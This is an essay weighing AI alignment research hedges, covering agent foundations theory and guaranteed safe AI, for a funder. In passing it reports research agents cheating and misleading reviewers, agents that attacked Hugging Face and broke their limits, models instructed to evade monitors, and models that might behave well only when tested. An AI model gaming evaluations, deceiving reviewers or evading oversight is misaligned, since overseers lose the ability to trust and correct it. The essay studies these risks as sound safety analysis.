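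The same reports contain some reassuring results. Most of the worrying results come from tests in which researchers told the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra conceals messages in innocent-looking text. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. If those flags depended partly on reading the model's reasoning, some of the drop could be because the monitors saw less. OpenAI has said it will not accept a further decline in monitorability beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that alignment generalises. Pachocki hopes monitors with direct access to a model's internal activity can help.

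### People can trust AI systems to do alignment research

DeepMind treats automation as a way to speed up alignment research, not as its main aim. But if AI progress became too fast for people to follow, Shah and colleagues would want each aligned system to help align the next. They note that this requires a model that really is aligned. Restrictions on a hostile model may stop it from doing severe harm, but they can't make it try its best at research. OpenAI relies more on automation, and plans to build an automated researcher and work with it on alignment. Pachocki doubts that anyone will soon develop a satisfactory theory of generalisation without help from more powerful AI.

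This premise could fail in two ways. AI systems doing alignment research might do well on problems with clear scores but make little progress on other problems, or they might introduce errors, deliberately or not, that people can't detect. Automated alignment research would then stop being useful, and so would any other mainstream plan that relies on it to keep up with accelerating progress.

The August study is encouraging about what AI agents can do in research. Chen and colleagues compared their agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. These researchers had up to eight hours to develop each idea and proposed 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. For all seven, the best AI method beat the best human one, and on average the agents passed the human result after 6.4 hours. The conditions favoured the agents, because the people could not revise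 their ideas after seeing the results, while the winning AI method was the best of roughly 150. Chen and colleagues don't present it as a direct comparison, and they acknowledge that researchers at leading companies might have done better.

A smaller experiment comes closer to the task that developers hope to automate. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used around 2,400 training examples and reached 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released version after Anthropic's full alignment training. However, the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment, and the audit covered only the ten failures that Sonnet was trying to fix.

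An agent can be capable without being trustworthy. Monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. None of the 39 became a winning method. The true rate could be higher, since 2.4% counts only the cheating that the monitors caught. Chen and colleagues also say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

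The researchers also chose these problems partly because fixed tests could decide whether a solution worked, which makes the research safer to automate. If nobody has identified a failure, there is no test for it that AI could use to improve its solutions. For problems such as supervising a more capable system, people would have to judge the answers themselves, so the study provides little evidence about whether AI can be trusted with the research that people find hardest to check.

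The agents also had very similar ideas. Of their methods targeting agreement with mistaken users, 98% trained the model on better answers it had generated itself, and of those targeting power-seeking, 95% belonged to a single family of training methods. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the published research that the agents read. Even a very large automated workforce could therefore repeat the assumptions of the people it learned from.

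### Whether researchers avoid the central problems

John Wentworth believes that human researchers already have this weakness. *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024) compares them to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. In his account, when researchers consider one of the central problems, they find no obvious place to start, flinch and go back to something easier. The field then comes to focus on problems that people can make progress on, whether or not those problems are obstacles to safe AI.

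If Wentworth is right, mainstream projects share errors even when their methods look different, because they all leave out the same difficult problems. A list of premises taken from published plans would not reveal this, since a problem nobody works on may not appear in any plan. But Wentworth mostly takes his claim as given and says he is not trying to convince doubters.

Examples of researchers preferring tractable problems are easy to find. The expert survey by O'Brien and colleagues would have given a low "promise" score to an essential problem that nobody knew how to approach. Chen and colleagues openly chose failures they could measure. Neither example shows that the tractable problems are the wrong ones, though that part of Wentworth's claim matters most to a funder.

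Commenters have raised several objections. Some doubt that researchers flinch from hard problems, since they can win respect by pointing out a new and important difficulty. The same pattern could arise because AI companies hire strong engineers, who naturally take up problems on which they can make immediate progress. Others compare Wentworth to the language researchers who insisted that neural networks had missed the true nature of language, shortly before those networks overtook the older methods. Work on easy problems may eventually solve hard ones. People may also need to align AI only well enough for it to help with the rest, although this works only if they can trust it with alignment research.

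The most important objection for hedging is that theorists, too, may choose problems because they are tractable. They can favour problems with elegant mathematical answers and, without experiments to correct them, spend years on models that leave out whatever makes real systems dangerous. Wentworth's argument gives a funder some reason to think that mainstream projects will fail together, but it doesn't show which minority programme is working on the right problem. When comparing proposals, the funder could ask each applicant what central difficulty the work addresses and what result would show that the approach was wrong.

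### Which failures would show in time

A change to a new kind of AI would probably be visible early, since developers would know they were building something different. A gradual loss of monitorability is also visible as long as somebody keeps measuring it, as OpenAI did with Astra. But a sudden jump in capability might give no clear warning, and the new system might already be able to resist correction.

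For the remaining premises, minor failures show early, but the most dangerous ones may not. The agents that attacked Hugging Face plainly broke their limits, but a model that behaved well whenever it suspected a test would get the same results as an aligned model until it had a real chance to act differently. Judges who approve an answer with a flaw they can't see record it as a success. Researchers can test judges on questions whose answers only the researchers know, but not on questions that nobody can answer. People will soon notice if automated researchers make no progress, but an error in a safety argument might stay hidden until a developer had relied on it.

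This affects the value of the theory group. Suppose that in half of the funder's 40%, developers would notice the failure in time to change course, and in the other half they would notice too late. If the group delivers in 10% of both kinds of case, it adds 4 points. But if developers would adopt its theory only after seeing their own methods fail, it delivers nothing in the second half and adds only 2 points. To add the other 2 points, the theory would have to change what developers do while their test results still look good, perhaps by giving them a way to expose a failure that those tests miss.

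## Assessing agent foundations as a hedge

The theory group in the running example works on agent foundations. Ten years ago this kind of mathematics made up most of what people called AI safety research, but few researchers do it now, and critics say it has produced nothing that engineers can use. Whether the group's work could still help where mainstream methods fail depends on what its members are trying to prove.

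### A program that must trust its successor

Suppose a program that runs a computer must never overwrite one particular file. The program can rewrite its own code, so before installing a new version of itself, it must verify that the new version will also protect the file. An adviser quoted in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) called this a nice model problem.

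The program takes an action only if it has a proof, in a formal system called T, that the action is safe. The new version follows the same rule and also uses T, but it is better at finding proofs. The old version can't work out in advance everything the new one will do, because a successor whose every move it could predict would be no cleverer than itself. It has to argue in general terms:

1. The new version will act only if T proves that the action is safe.
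2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So whatever the new version does will be safe.

The argument fails at step 2. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) calls this the Löbian obstacle, after a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. To use step 2 for some statement P, such as "this action is safe", the old version must prove inside T that if T proves P, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only if T proves P. The old version would therefore need its own proof that each action is safe, which removes the point of having a cleverer successor. If T could prove step 2 for every P, it would prove every P, including the false ones.

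The theorem has a short proof. Write □P for "T proves P", and suppose that T proves □P → P. A standard technique for constructing self-referring sentences gives a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → P.

1. If T proves L, then T proves □L → P, because the two are equivalent.
2. If T proves L, then T also proves □L, because checking a proof is a simple calculation that T can reproduce.
3. Together these mean that if T proves L, then T proves P. In symbols, □L → □P.
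4. By assumption, □P → P. So □L → P.
5. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so T has now proved L, and therefore T also proves □L.
6. Steps 4 and 5 give P.

All of this reasoning works inside T, so T proves P.

One way round the obstacle is to give each version a slightly weaker proof system than the one before, because a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is reliable. However, this allows only a fixed number of upgrades. Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented a form of this approach in an existing theorem prover in 2015. Their method works for any chosen number of upgrades if the user assumes that certain very large infinite sets exist.

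One of Open Philanthropy's advisers thought a finite chain like this might be an easy solution. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, replied that finite chains help in a sense but don't address the underlying difficulty. He thought the obstacle arose because the best existing models of abstract reasoning can't handle a reasoner that reasons about itself.

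Soares used logic because it already has good tools for making claims about what a program will do, not because he expected anyone to build powerful AI out of theorem provers. Real systems will rely on rules of thumb, but he argued that a rule of thumb probably won't work very well if the method it approximates doesn't work. Another adviser suspected that the obstacle disappears for systems that reason with probabilities and judge their own reliability from experience, as people do. Soares mostly agreed and said that MIRI wanted to turn this intuition into a theory.

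A solution would be most useful if people could not trust AI systems to do alignment research. If each system helps align the next and people can't check the later ones themselves, they need some other reason to believe that the original goals survive, and no current theory provides one.

### Four other lines of work

Logical uncertainty concerns claims that a reasoner could settle in principle but hasn't had time to work out. Standard probability theory assumes that anyone who knows the rules of a calculation also knows its result. In Soares's example, someone who hasn't calculated a distant digit of π should think it as likely to be a 5 as a 3. In 2016 MIRI researchers published a method called logical induction, which learns from patterns such as the frequency of digits and also respects the logical relations between claims. Soares had been surprised that the simplest ways of doing these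 two things were incompatible. Logical induction is far too slow for practical use. If people with AI assistance turned out to be unable to judge work beyond their own ability, a developed theory of logical uncertainty could help them decide how much confidence a claim deserves before anyone has checked it.

Researchers on embedded agency study agents that are part of the world they reason about. The best-known mathematical model of an ideal agent, AIXI, exchanges observations, rewards and actions with an environment but is not located in it, whereas a real AI runs on a physical computer that is part of its environment. Soares and Fallenstein describe an evolutionary algorithm tasked with making an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm used tracks on the circuit board as a radio to amplify signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the parts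 that seemed relevant would never have revealed this solution. Soares and Fallenstein also argue that agents which score well on a standard measure of machine intelligence would probably seize control of their own observations instead of doing what the designers intended. Research on embedded agency addresses the premise that good behaviour carries over from tests to real use, since every test leaves out something that a capable system might use.

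Embedded agency also raises problems in decision theory. Suppose two identical programs must each choose whether to cooperate with or betray the other, and neither can physically influence the other. Standard causal reasoning recommends betrayal, because it holds the other program's choice fixed. But identical programs always choose alike, so both would do better by cooperating. A better theory would need a way to work out what would happen if a program chose differently, even though its code already determines its choice. It would also need a criterion for what counts as a copy, for instance whether a program that makes the same choice 98% of the time is close enough.

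Vanessa Kosoy leads the learning-theoretic agenda, which seeks mathematical guarantees about how well agents learn. A conventional Bayesian learner assumes that one of its hypotheses is true. No agent inside the world can expect this, because the world is too complicated for it to represent fully. Kosoy's approach, infra-Bayesianism, lets a hypothesis be a set of probability distributions and seeks guarantees that hold in the worst case within that set. A finished version might supply part of the missing theory of how models generalise, but it would begin with idealised learners, and someone would still have to connect it to real ones.

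Natural abstractions research, associated with John Wentworth, starts from the idea that different minds studying the same world will tend to form similar concepts. If they do, researchers might be able to find human concepts, such as "person", inside a system with an unfamiliar design. This would be valuable if future systems did not resemble current ones.

None of these programmes deals directly with a sudden jump in capability. A theory already complete by then would help, because developers would not have to learn from their mistakes, but one that still needed years of testing on real systems would be ready no sooner than any other method.

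### How a theory could make real systems safer

Supporters of this research often disagree about how it would help, or leave it unclear. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) distinguished four arguments for highly reliable agent design, MIRI's name for the core of agent foundations. The most modest is that the research will teach people something useful about safety along the way. For example, work on decision theory might explain how an AI with a flawed decision procedure could fail. This may well be true, but it doesn't show that a grant to theorists is better than any other grant.

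The other three arguments are more ambitious.

- Clearer concepts: researchers are confused about agents in the way that people were once confused about infinity or electromagnetism. Becoming less confused would help them to predict, detect and fix safety problems, even if no exact theory results.
- A precise theory to build from: researchers would learn enough about rational agents to construct one from the ground up, with a good understanding of how it reasons.
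- Understanding of systems built by other means: a still more powerful theory would let people predict roughly what any agent will do, including a neural network whose workings they can't read.

Rice and Manheim state the difference between the last two arguments in logical terms. Let P(x) mean that people can understand and predict how AI system x will act. A theory to build from has to make P(x) true for at least one advanced system, while the last argument needs a theory that makes it true for all of them.

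The choice between these routes matters a great deal for a hedge, because a theory to build from is useful if developers are willing to build something new. They could become willing if the current approach stalled, or if they saw their methods fail and stopped. Soares thought that basic research could influence which kind of powerful AI arrives first, and he suspected that Open Philanthropy's advisers were less hopeful about this. Developers have since spent vast sums on neural networks, which makes such influence seem less likely.

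If mainstream methods fail while AI still consists of neural networks, the theory has to apply to neural networks to be useful. Only the first and third of these routes can achieve that. The third is very demanding, and clearer concepts would rarely make a system safe without further work. In the running example, the funder should therefore not count a helpful new concept as a full success.

All three ambitious arguments also include the claim that aligning AI smarter than people is impossible without this research. The funder can reject that claim and still make the grant, because a hedge only has to work in some of the cases where other methods fail.

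### What Open Philanthropy concluded

In 2016, Open Philanthropy arranged for four technical advisers, seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review five papers and results that MIRI considered particularly noteworthy. Most reviewers found the work nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisers compared the whole output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, all the leading AI systems are built with deep learning.

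Fallenstein and Kumar's paper on trusting successors was the exception. Its external reviewer called the results an important milestone and guessed that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. But the reviewer pointed out that nobody had tried the method on an actual self-updating program, and that Fallenstein and Kumar did not seem to have built the proof checker such a program would need. Soares accepted this and reported that a follow-up project was under way but going slowly because the theorem prover needed more development.

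The review was a limited test of MIRI's productivity. Open Philanthropy asked for papers by newer staff to judge what additional researchers might contribute. Logical induction received only internal reviews, because MIRI had not yet written it up. MIRI had also predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. That may have been correct, but a funder can't easily use such a prediction to tell the two cases apart. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 despite its reservations, partly because it was unsure of its own judgement.

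Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, explained his own view in 2017. He had spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda for the review. He agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying, and that people should be very worried about an advanced AI if they couldn't describe how it worked in a way that made them confident it was aligned. But he had three main reservations about whether MIRI's research would provide such a description.

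Dewey's central technical objection was that the research aimed at complete axiomatic descriptions, sets of axioms that fully describe some aspect of good reasoning. He had found no case of anyone using such a description to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system, or to design a system that avoided one. AIXI came closest to what MIRI wanted. Two accomplished machine learning researchers told him that it inspired them, but engineers had not been able to apply it. He also doubted that practical approximations would keep the properties that made the axioms attractive. In theory, a neural network that predicts its next input could be described as an approximation to an ideal reasoner, but the description might reveal nothing about how the network could fail.

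His second reservation was that few AI researchers supported the work. He thought MIRI's unusual style and its position outside universities probably did not explain this, because the same researchers had shown interest in other problems that MIRI proposed. Finally, he was about 75% confident that other research looked more promising, especially training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of.

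Dewey gave about a 25% chance that the theory would apply to early advanced AI systems. He gave it about a 20% chance of significantly helping researchers build aligned systems if it reached a high level of maturity and they did relatively little other alignment work. He lowered this estimate to about 10% to account for other alignment research, which might make the theory unnecessary. He used the 10% figure for his decision and still favoured supporting some of the work. He also thought it very likely that parts of his assessment would prove mistaken.

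Soares replied that Dewey had described the case for the research fairly well, but he worried less that any small bug would cause a catastrophe than that an early design choice would make a system extremely hard to align later. For example, the designers of the C programming language chose a way to mark the end of a piece of text in the early 1970s, and it was still causing security flaws decades later. Soares thought AIXI had had little influence partly because it combined ideas that the field already used. He considered Shannon's work on information and Bayesian probability better examples of useful theory, which machine learning researchers use to justify and evaluate their methods.

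Soares's reply answers the charge that basic theory never helps, but not Dewey's narrower point. Bayesian probability shows that an ideal can be useful in machine learning even though no system follows it exactly. But Soares did not name a case in which a complete description of an ideal agent had fixed a real one. Dewey had said that attempts to find such a case would be very informative and were the most likely way to make him more optimistic.

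### Putting Dewey's figures into the calculation

Dewey's 10% measures something different from the 10% in the running example. His 20% is closer to the probability the funder needs, because it excludes most of what other research might achieve. It may still be too high, because it applies to a case where researchers did little other alignment work, rather than one where they tried and failed.

Both of his figures are also conditional on the theory having already matured, so the funder has to multiply by the chance that it will mature in time. The table includes this factor, using Dewey's 20% and the 40% chance that the mainstream fails.

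| Chance that the theory matures in time | Chance that it delivers when the mainstream fails | Added to the overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4 points |
| 20% | 4% | 1.6 points |
| 5% | 1% | 0.4 points |

The first row matches the running example, so a funder who starts from Dewey's 20% has to believe that her grant gives the theory an even chance of maturing in time, which seems optimistic for $10 million over two years. But the deception tests add only 0.4 points, and the theory group adds more if its chance of maturing is above 5%.

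Dewey's 20% estimate is nine years old. He expected the theory to be less applicable if advanced AI came soon, because it would then probably resemble the machine learning systems of the time, and events since 2017 have moved in that direction. But much of his 25% for applicability came from the possibility that advanced AI would not look like those systems, so he was already treating the theory partly as a hedge against a change of paradigm. He also didn't know how to get much evidence about whether the theory would work after such a change.

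### MIRI's withdrawal and the case for continuing

In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. Its leaders had come to think alignment research was very unlikely to make enough progress in time, and they wanted governments to agree to halt the development of AI smarter than people. MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had already said that too little time remained for agent foundations to have a significant effect.

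A funder should take this seriously, because MIRI's leaders were more pessimistic about mainstream research than almost anyone and so had more reason to want a hedge. They still moved away from theory, presumably because they thought it had very little chance of delivering in time or that policy work would do more good. The first reason would lower the funder's 10%, but the second would not, because she is comparing theory with deception tests, not with a campaign for a treaty. Neither reason implies that the mathematical problems are the wrong ones.

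David Manheim, Rice's co-author on the survey of arguments, thought Yudkowsky's conclusion was premature. He wrote in 2023 that estimates of the time remaining were uncertain, and that a short deadline reduces the chances of every approach, not only the mathematical ones. He also expected that methods good enough for the first human-level systems might fail for much more capable ones. If policy and supervision kept the first systems under control for a decade or two, theorists would have that time to work on the harder problem.

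Manheim accepted that agent foundations was unlikely to lead directly to safety within a few years. He saw its nearer benefits as indirect, since many machine learning projects on safety investigate problems that theorists had identified years before. This is a reasonable defence of the field's past value but a weaker case for funding it as a hedge, because a problem that mainstream researchers have already taken up gives the funder little protection if mainstream research fails. He also pointed out, more usefully for the funder, that people who are good at this mathematics are often less suited to experiments on neural networks.

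### Whether the theory has enough contact with evidence

Alex Altair runs Dovetail, a small group that studies the mathematics of agents. In *Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025), he wrote that he found it hard even to imagine how experiments would be relevant to his work. An anonymous commenter, self-described as an outsider to AI safety, wrote a reply longer than the post.

The commenter argued that for every elegant mathematical model that captures something important about the world, a vast number of similar models do not, and that we can tell them apart only by testing them against evidence. Powerful AI agents may not exist yet, but theories of agency can already be tested on people and on AI models that act somewhat like agents and cost little to experiment on. If a theory doesn't help explain either, the commenter saw no reason to trust it about the first powerful systems. Soares himself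 had predicted that the first artificial minds would be "a terrible spaghetti-code mess" without a clearly separate goal. The commenter also suspected that computation, which theorists often use as a comparison, may be unusual in having such a simple and general theory.

Another commenter, aysja, replied that Turing machines, information theory and several of Einstein's ideas began with thought and mathematics. Most experiments also lead to nothing, aysja argued, so a high failure rate doesn't rule out a method whose rare successes are valuable enough. The critic answered that those theories became reliable only after scientists tested and corrected them.

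But aysja's argument gives the funder no way to tell whether the theory's chance of success is 10% or 0.1%. The predictions the critic demands, about people and existing AI models, would give her a way to tell, and producing them wouldn't require theorists to stop doing mathematics. In a related exchange, a defender of the field said the aim was a theory with testable predictions about current and near-future systems. A sceptic asked to see those predictions and described a persistent failure to connect the field's idealised models to real systems.

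### Who does the research now

Work on agent foundations has continued beyond MIRI's main involvement in it. According to LessWrong's *Agent Foundations* page, which collects posts on the subject, Abram Demski announced in August 2024 that he was leaving MIRI and looking for funding, and he was still publishing on Löb's theorem in November 2025. The page also shows work continuing in several small groups.

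- Kosoy released three papers on predicting sequences between April and September 2026. Two papers from 2025, one on infra-Bayesian decisions and one on learning from ambiguous feedback, appeared in the *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research*, an academic series.
- Dovetail ran a fellowship in 2025, and its fellows were giving talks in early 2026.
- Cole Wyeth has published on the safety of AIXI-like agents and on algorithms related to them. A new organisation called AIXI Labs announced itself in July 2026.
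- James Payor published a small result on self-trusting programs in May 2025. Other researchers have since written about agents that get stuck distrusting themselves and about new directions from logical induction.
- A paper on natural abstractions from September 2025 concerns hidden variables that stay stable between different ways of describing the world.

Organisers also announced agent foundations meetings at Carnegie Mellon University for 2025 and 2026. The field is therefore active, and the academic papers suggest that at least some of its mathematics now meets the standards of conventional machine learning theory. That partly answers Dewey's worry about outside interest. But none of the titles on the page is about an AI developer using these results to make a system safer.

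The field has therefore been productive in mathematics. Logical induction was a real advance on a problem that had occupied logicians and philosophers, and researchers have even used Löb's theorem to design programs that read each other's code and cooperate without being open to exploitation. But the charge that the field is unproductive is correct so far when applied to usable safety methods.

### What would show that the theory can't help

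A programme that has not produced a usable method might still produce one in the cases where the mainstream fails. How much its past failure counts against it depends partly on how hard people have tried. If 500 theorists had worked on these problems for ten years without a usable result, that would be strong evidence against the programme, but Arb Research counted only three people on the learning-theoretic agenda. Progress may also be slow for good reasons. In *My research agenda in agent foundations* (2023), Altair expected even incremental results to take years, and hoped for a substantial body of results only after about six years.

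Better evidence would come from testing the theory on existing systems. One question in Altair's agenda is how to tell whether a machine learning system contains an optimiser, a process that steers the world towards a narrow range of outcomes. Suppose researchers trained some small networks to pursue a goal and others to do similar tasks without one. A useful theory should help them tell the two groups apart before they see how the networks behave in new situations. If it repeatedly failed on such simple cases, it would be unlikely to help with a powerful neural network whose goals nobody knew.

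The same failure would count for less if future AI were quite different from today's systems. For that case, the funder could look at how widely the theory applies. Altair keeps a list of examples that a good theory of optimisation should handle, including biological evolution, people and a ball rolling down a hill. A definition that works for very different examples on that list is more likely to work for an unfamiliar kind of AI than one fitted to a single example. This is weaker evidence than a successful test on a real AI system, but researchers can't run that test on AI that hasn't been built.

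The funder can apply this distinction to the running example by splitting the 40% chance of mainstream failure into two parts. Suppose developers have moved to a different kind of AI in 10 of the 40 points and still use neural networks in the other 30. If the theory group delivers in 25% of the first part and 5% of the second, it adds 2.5 points and 1.5 points, the same total of 4 as before. If experiments then showed that its ideas did not work on neural networks at all, the group would still be worth 2.5 points, but only to a funder who believes both in the 10% chance of a new kind of AI and in the group's 25% chance of delivering in that case.

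## Assessing formal safety guarantees as a hedge

Researchers working on guaranteed safe AI aim to show only that a system meets a safety specification within a stated model of the world, so they don't need a complete theory of agents. This appeals to a funder looking for a hedge because a proof covers every situation in the model, including untested ones, though the model itself may be wrong.

### The three parts of a guarantee

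*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined this family of approaches. A guaranteed safe system comes with a quantitative guarantee produced by three components.

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world, including what the modellers are unsure about.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, for example by setting a maximum probability of injury.
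- The verifier checks whether the system, or one of its outputs, meets the specification according to the world model. It also produces evidence that other people can audit.

The guarantee can be either a proof that the system always meets the specification or an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't. A weaker version is an estimate of that limit that becomes more accurate as the verifier uses more computing power.

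Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Once engineers understood the theory better, the rate fell below 0.4% per decade. Dalrymple and colleagues think developers of dangerous AI should likewise have to give a positive demonstration of safety, and that tests alone can't provide one.

Each component can be weak or strong, and the paper ranks the options on three scales.

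| Component | Weak version | Intermediate version | Strongest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (levels 0–5) | Assumptions stay hidden in the training data | Experts fully audit a model of causes and effects | No model, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | Human judges follow their intuitions | Engineers write formal rules for a few limited properties | The specification covers everything people might want in every context |
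| Verifier (0–10) | Researchers run whatever tests occur to them | An automated search would cover every input if it ran forever | A proof is short enough for people to read and check |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier in the top three levels, where either the search has a known limit on what it has missed or a proof covers everything. High levels are harder to reach on the other two scales, which rate the world model and the safety specification. Nobody is likely to write down everything that people want, so a realistic specification covers only some kinds of harm. A developer can also mix levels within one system, for example by modelling its sensors rigorously and the people around it more loosely.

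### One engineering task from start to finish

One of the paper's examples is translating a program from one language to another. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an article from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), describes a similar project from 2026. A group called the Lean FRO used general-purpose AI, with no special training in theorem proving, to translate zlib, a compression library found in almost every computer, into Lean. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. The group proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns exactly the original data.

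With the three components, a task like this would go as follows.

1. Engineers write the world model, which covers the inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do. They might assume that an attacker can supply any file but can't tamper with the computer's memory.
2. They write the specification. For every file x, decompress(compress(x)) = x. A fuller version would also require the new program to behave like the old one and rule out certain kinds of security flaw.
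3. A language model writes the new program, along with a proof that it meets the specification.
4. The verifier checks every step of the proof. If one doesn't follow from the others, the verifier rejects the proof and the language model tries again.
5. The engineers release the program only after the verifier has accepted it.

Testing a million files could still miss an error that affects another file. The proof covers all possible files, including any designed by an attacker. The engineers don't have to trust the language model either, because if it inserted a bug that corrupted files, no valid proof could exist.

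However, a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy the equation in step 2, even though it would compress nothing. An engineer would spot this at once, but a similar gap in a specification for a power grid or a medical adviser could be much harder to notice. The world model can also fail. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs did not cover.

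### Which premises the scheme avoids and which it adds

For a powerful general-purpose AI, the verifier would allow only the actions it could show to be safe. The scheme would then no longer depend on good behaviour carrying over from tests to situations that cannot be tested. An AI would gain nothing by behaving well only when it suspected a test, because the verifier would judge each action by its predicted effects, not the AI's motives.

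A formal guarantee also relies less on future systems resembling current ones, because it does not depend on how developers built the AI or whether anyone can interpret it. People would not have to judge each piece of work that was beyond their ability, although they would still have to judge the specification and the world model.

In return, the scheme adds several premises:

- The world model includes every important way in which the AI could cause serious harm.
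- The specification rules out those harms without also ruling out most useful actions.
- The verifier can handle systems large enough to matter, and quickly enough for people to use them.
- The AI can affect the world only through outputs that the verifier checks. Dalrymple and colleagues leave the method of containment open, but a gatekeeper is useless against a system that finds another way out.

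These premises are easier to examine than a neural network's hidden goals, because engineers can read, debate and correct a list of assumptions. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan for a large ARIA programme, Ammann writes that as verification grows, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". People would therefore have fewer things to check, but an error in any of them would matter more.

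### How an error in the world model limits the guarantee

Suppose a verifier proves that an AI system will cause a disaster with a probability of at most one in a million. The proof is flawless, but it applies only within the world model. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that the model omits something decisive, such as a chemical reaction that nobody had thought of. If m is the chance of such an omission and b is the proven limit, then in the real world:

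P(disaster) ≤ (1 − m) × b + m

The final m is the worst case, in which disaster always follows when the model is wrong. With these figures, the limit is 0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05, or about 5%. The table shows that a stronger proof would help very little.

| Chance that the model omits something decisive | Limit proven within the model | Worst-case limit in the real world |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in a million | About 5% |
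| 5% | 1 in a billion | About 5% |
| 1% | 1 in a million | About 1% |
| 1% | 1 in a thousand | About 1.1% |

A proof a thousand times weaker is therefore more reassuring if its model is better. To bring the real limit on the risk near one in a million, the modellers would have to be almost that sure they had left nothing out, and it is hard to see how anyone could justify such confidence in a model of the whole world.

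The risk could be well below 5%, since many omissions would be harmless. If only one in ten led to disaster, the figure would be about 0.5%. But a capable AI searching for ways to achieve a goal would not encounter the model's gaps at random. An action that works because of something the model omits may look both safe and unusually effective, so the search could favour it. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the same problem with specifications, where a measure that usually tracks harm can stop doing so once a system optimises against that measure.

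Small errors also add up over time. The paper gives a formula for a system that takes n steps, where the model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step. If the verifier proves that the system meets its specification within the model, the chance that it does so in reality is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in 10,000, a system that takes 1,000 steps has at least a 90% chance of meeting the specification. After 10,000 steps, the guaranteed minimum is 37%. Keeping it at 99% over 10,000 steps would require an error rate of about one in a million.

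One remedy is to check each action against several models. Two models that each have a 5% chance of missing something decisive would both fail only 0.25% of the time if their errors were independent. As with Dung and Mai's ten techniques, the benefit disappears if the models always fail together.

Another remedy is to make the model deliberately cautious. For example, it can list a range of things a person might do instead of predicting one, and the verifier must show that the AI's action is safe for all of them. A wider range makes it less likely that the person will do something the model left out, but it also makes it harder to prove that any useful action is safe. A gatekeeper that allowed for every possible response to a piece of advice would probably never approve any advice.

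### Whether anyone could model the physical world

The best-known critique concerns this component. Formal verification draws conclusions from fully specified rules, but Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, pointed out that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of rules. Even with such rules, Dickson argued, sufficiently accurate data about the starting conditions would be hard to obtain. A proof that a new molecule is harmless would require facts about human cells that nobody has measured. Dickson was also puzzled that leading advocates had mostly dismissed these limits, since engineers have understood them for decades.

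*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, made the point more bluntly. Biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, and they have only recently noticed some of it in the gut. The speaker thought some proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Dalrymple and colleagues had already offered three replies to this kind of objection. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so a poor model produces a weaker guarantee instead of a false one. This works for uncertainties the modellers know about, but not for the omissions in the calculation above, since nobody can assign a probability to a reaction they haven't imagined. The modellers could only add a general allowance for ignorance, which would then dominate the result.

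Their second reply is that an AI that can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans must itself predict the world well, so good enough models must be possible. But a gatekeeper has the harder task, because its model must cover every route to disaster, while an attacker needs to understand only one. The AI's understanding might also be available only inside the system that people are trying to guard against.

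The third reply is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. If the world is too complicated for a gatekeeper, it is also too complicated for testing. This seems right, and it is a good reason not to treat model error as a problem only for formal methods. But it shows only that guaranteed safety may be no worse than the alternatives, and a funder needs a hedge that works in some cases where the alternatives fail.

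Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied to Dickson in the discussion under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms and accepted that the limited use of formal methods is some evidence of serious obstacles. But he drew a different conclusion because he expected much more powerful adversaries, and AI systems much better at mathematics, within a decade. AI systems have since become much better at mathematics, perhaps sooner than he expected, but Dickson had not identified a lack of mathematical skill as the obstacle.

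### Whether anyone could define harm

Even a perfect world model would only predict an action's consequences, so the specification has to define which consequences are acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and what happens next, and reasonable people disagree about borderline cases. The developer could instead require the chatbot never to give advice that it believes to be harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to read its beliefs, which interpretability researchers don't yet have.

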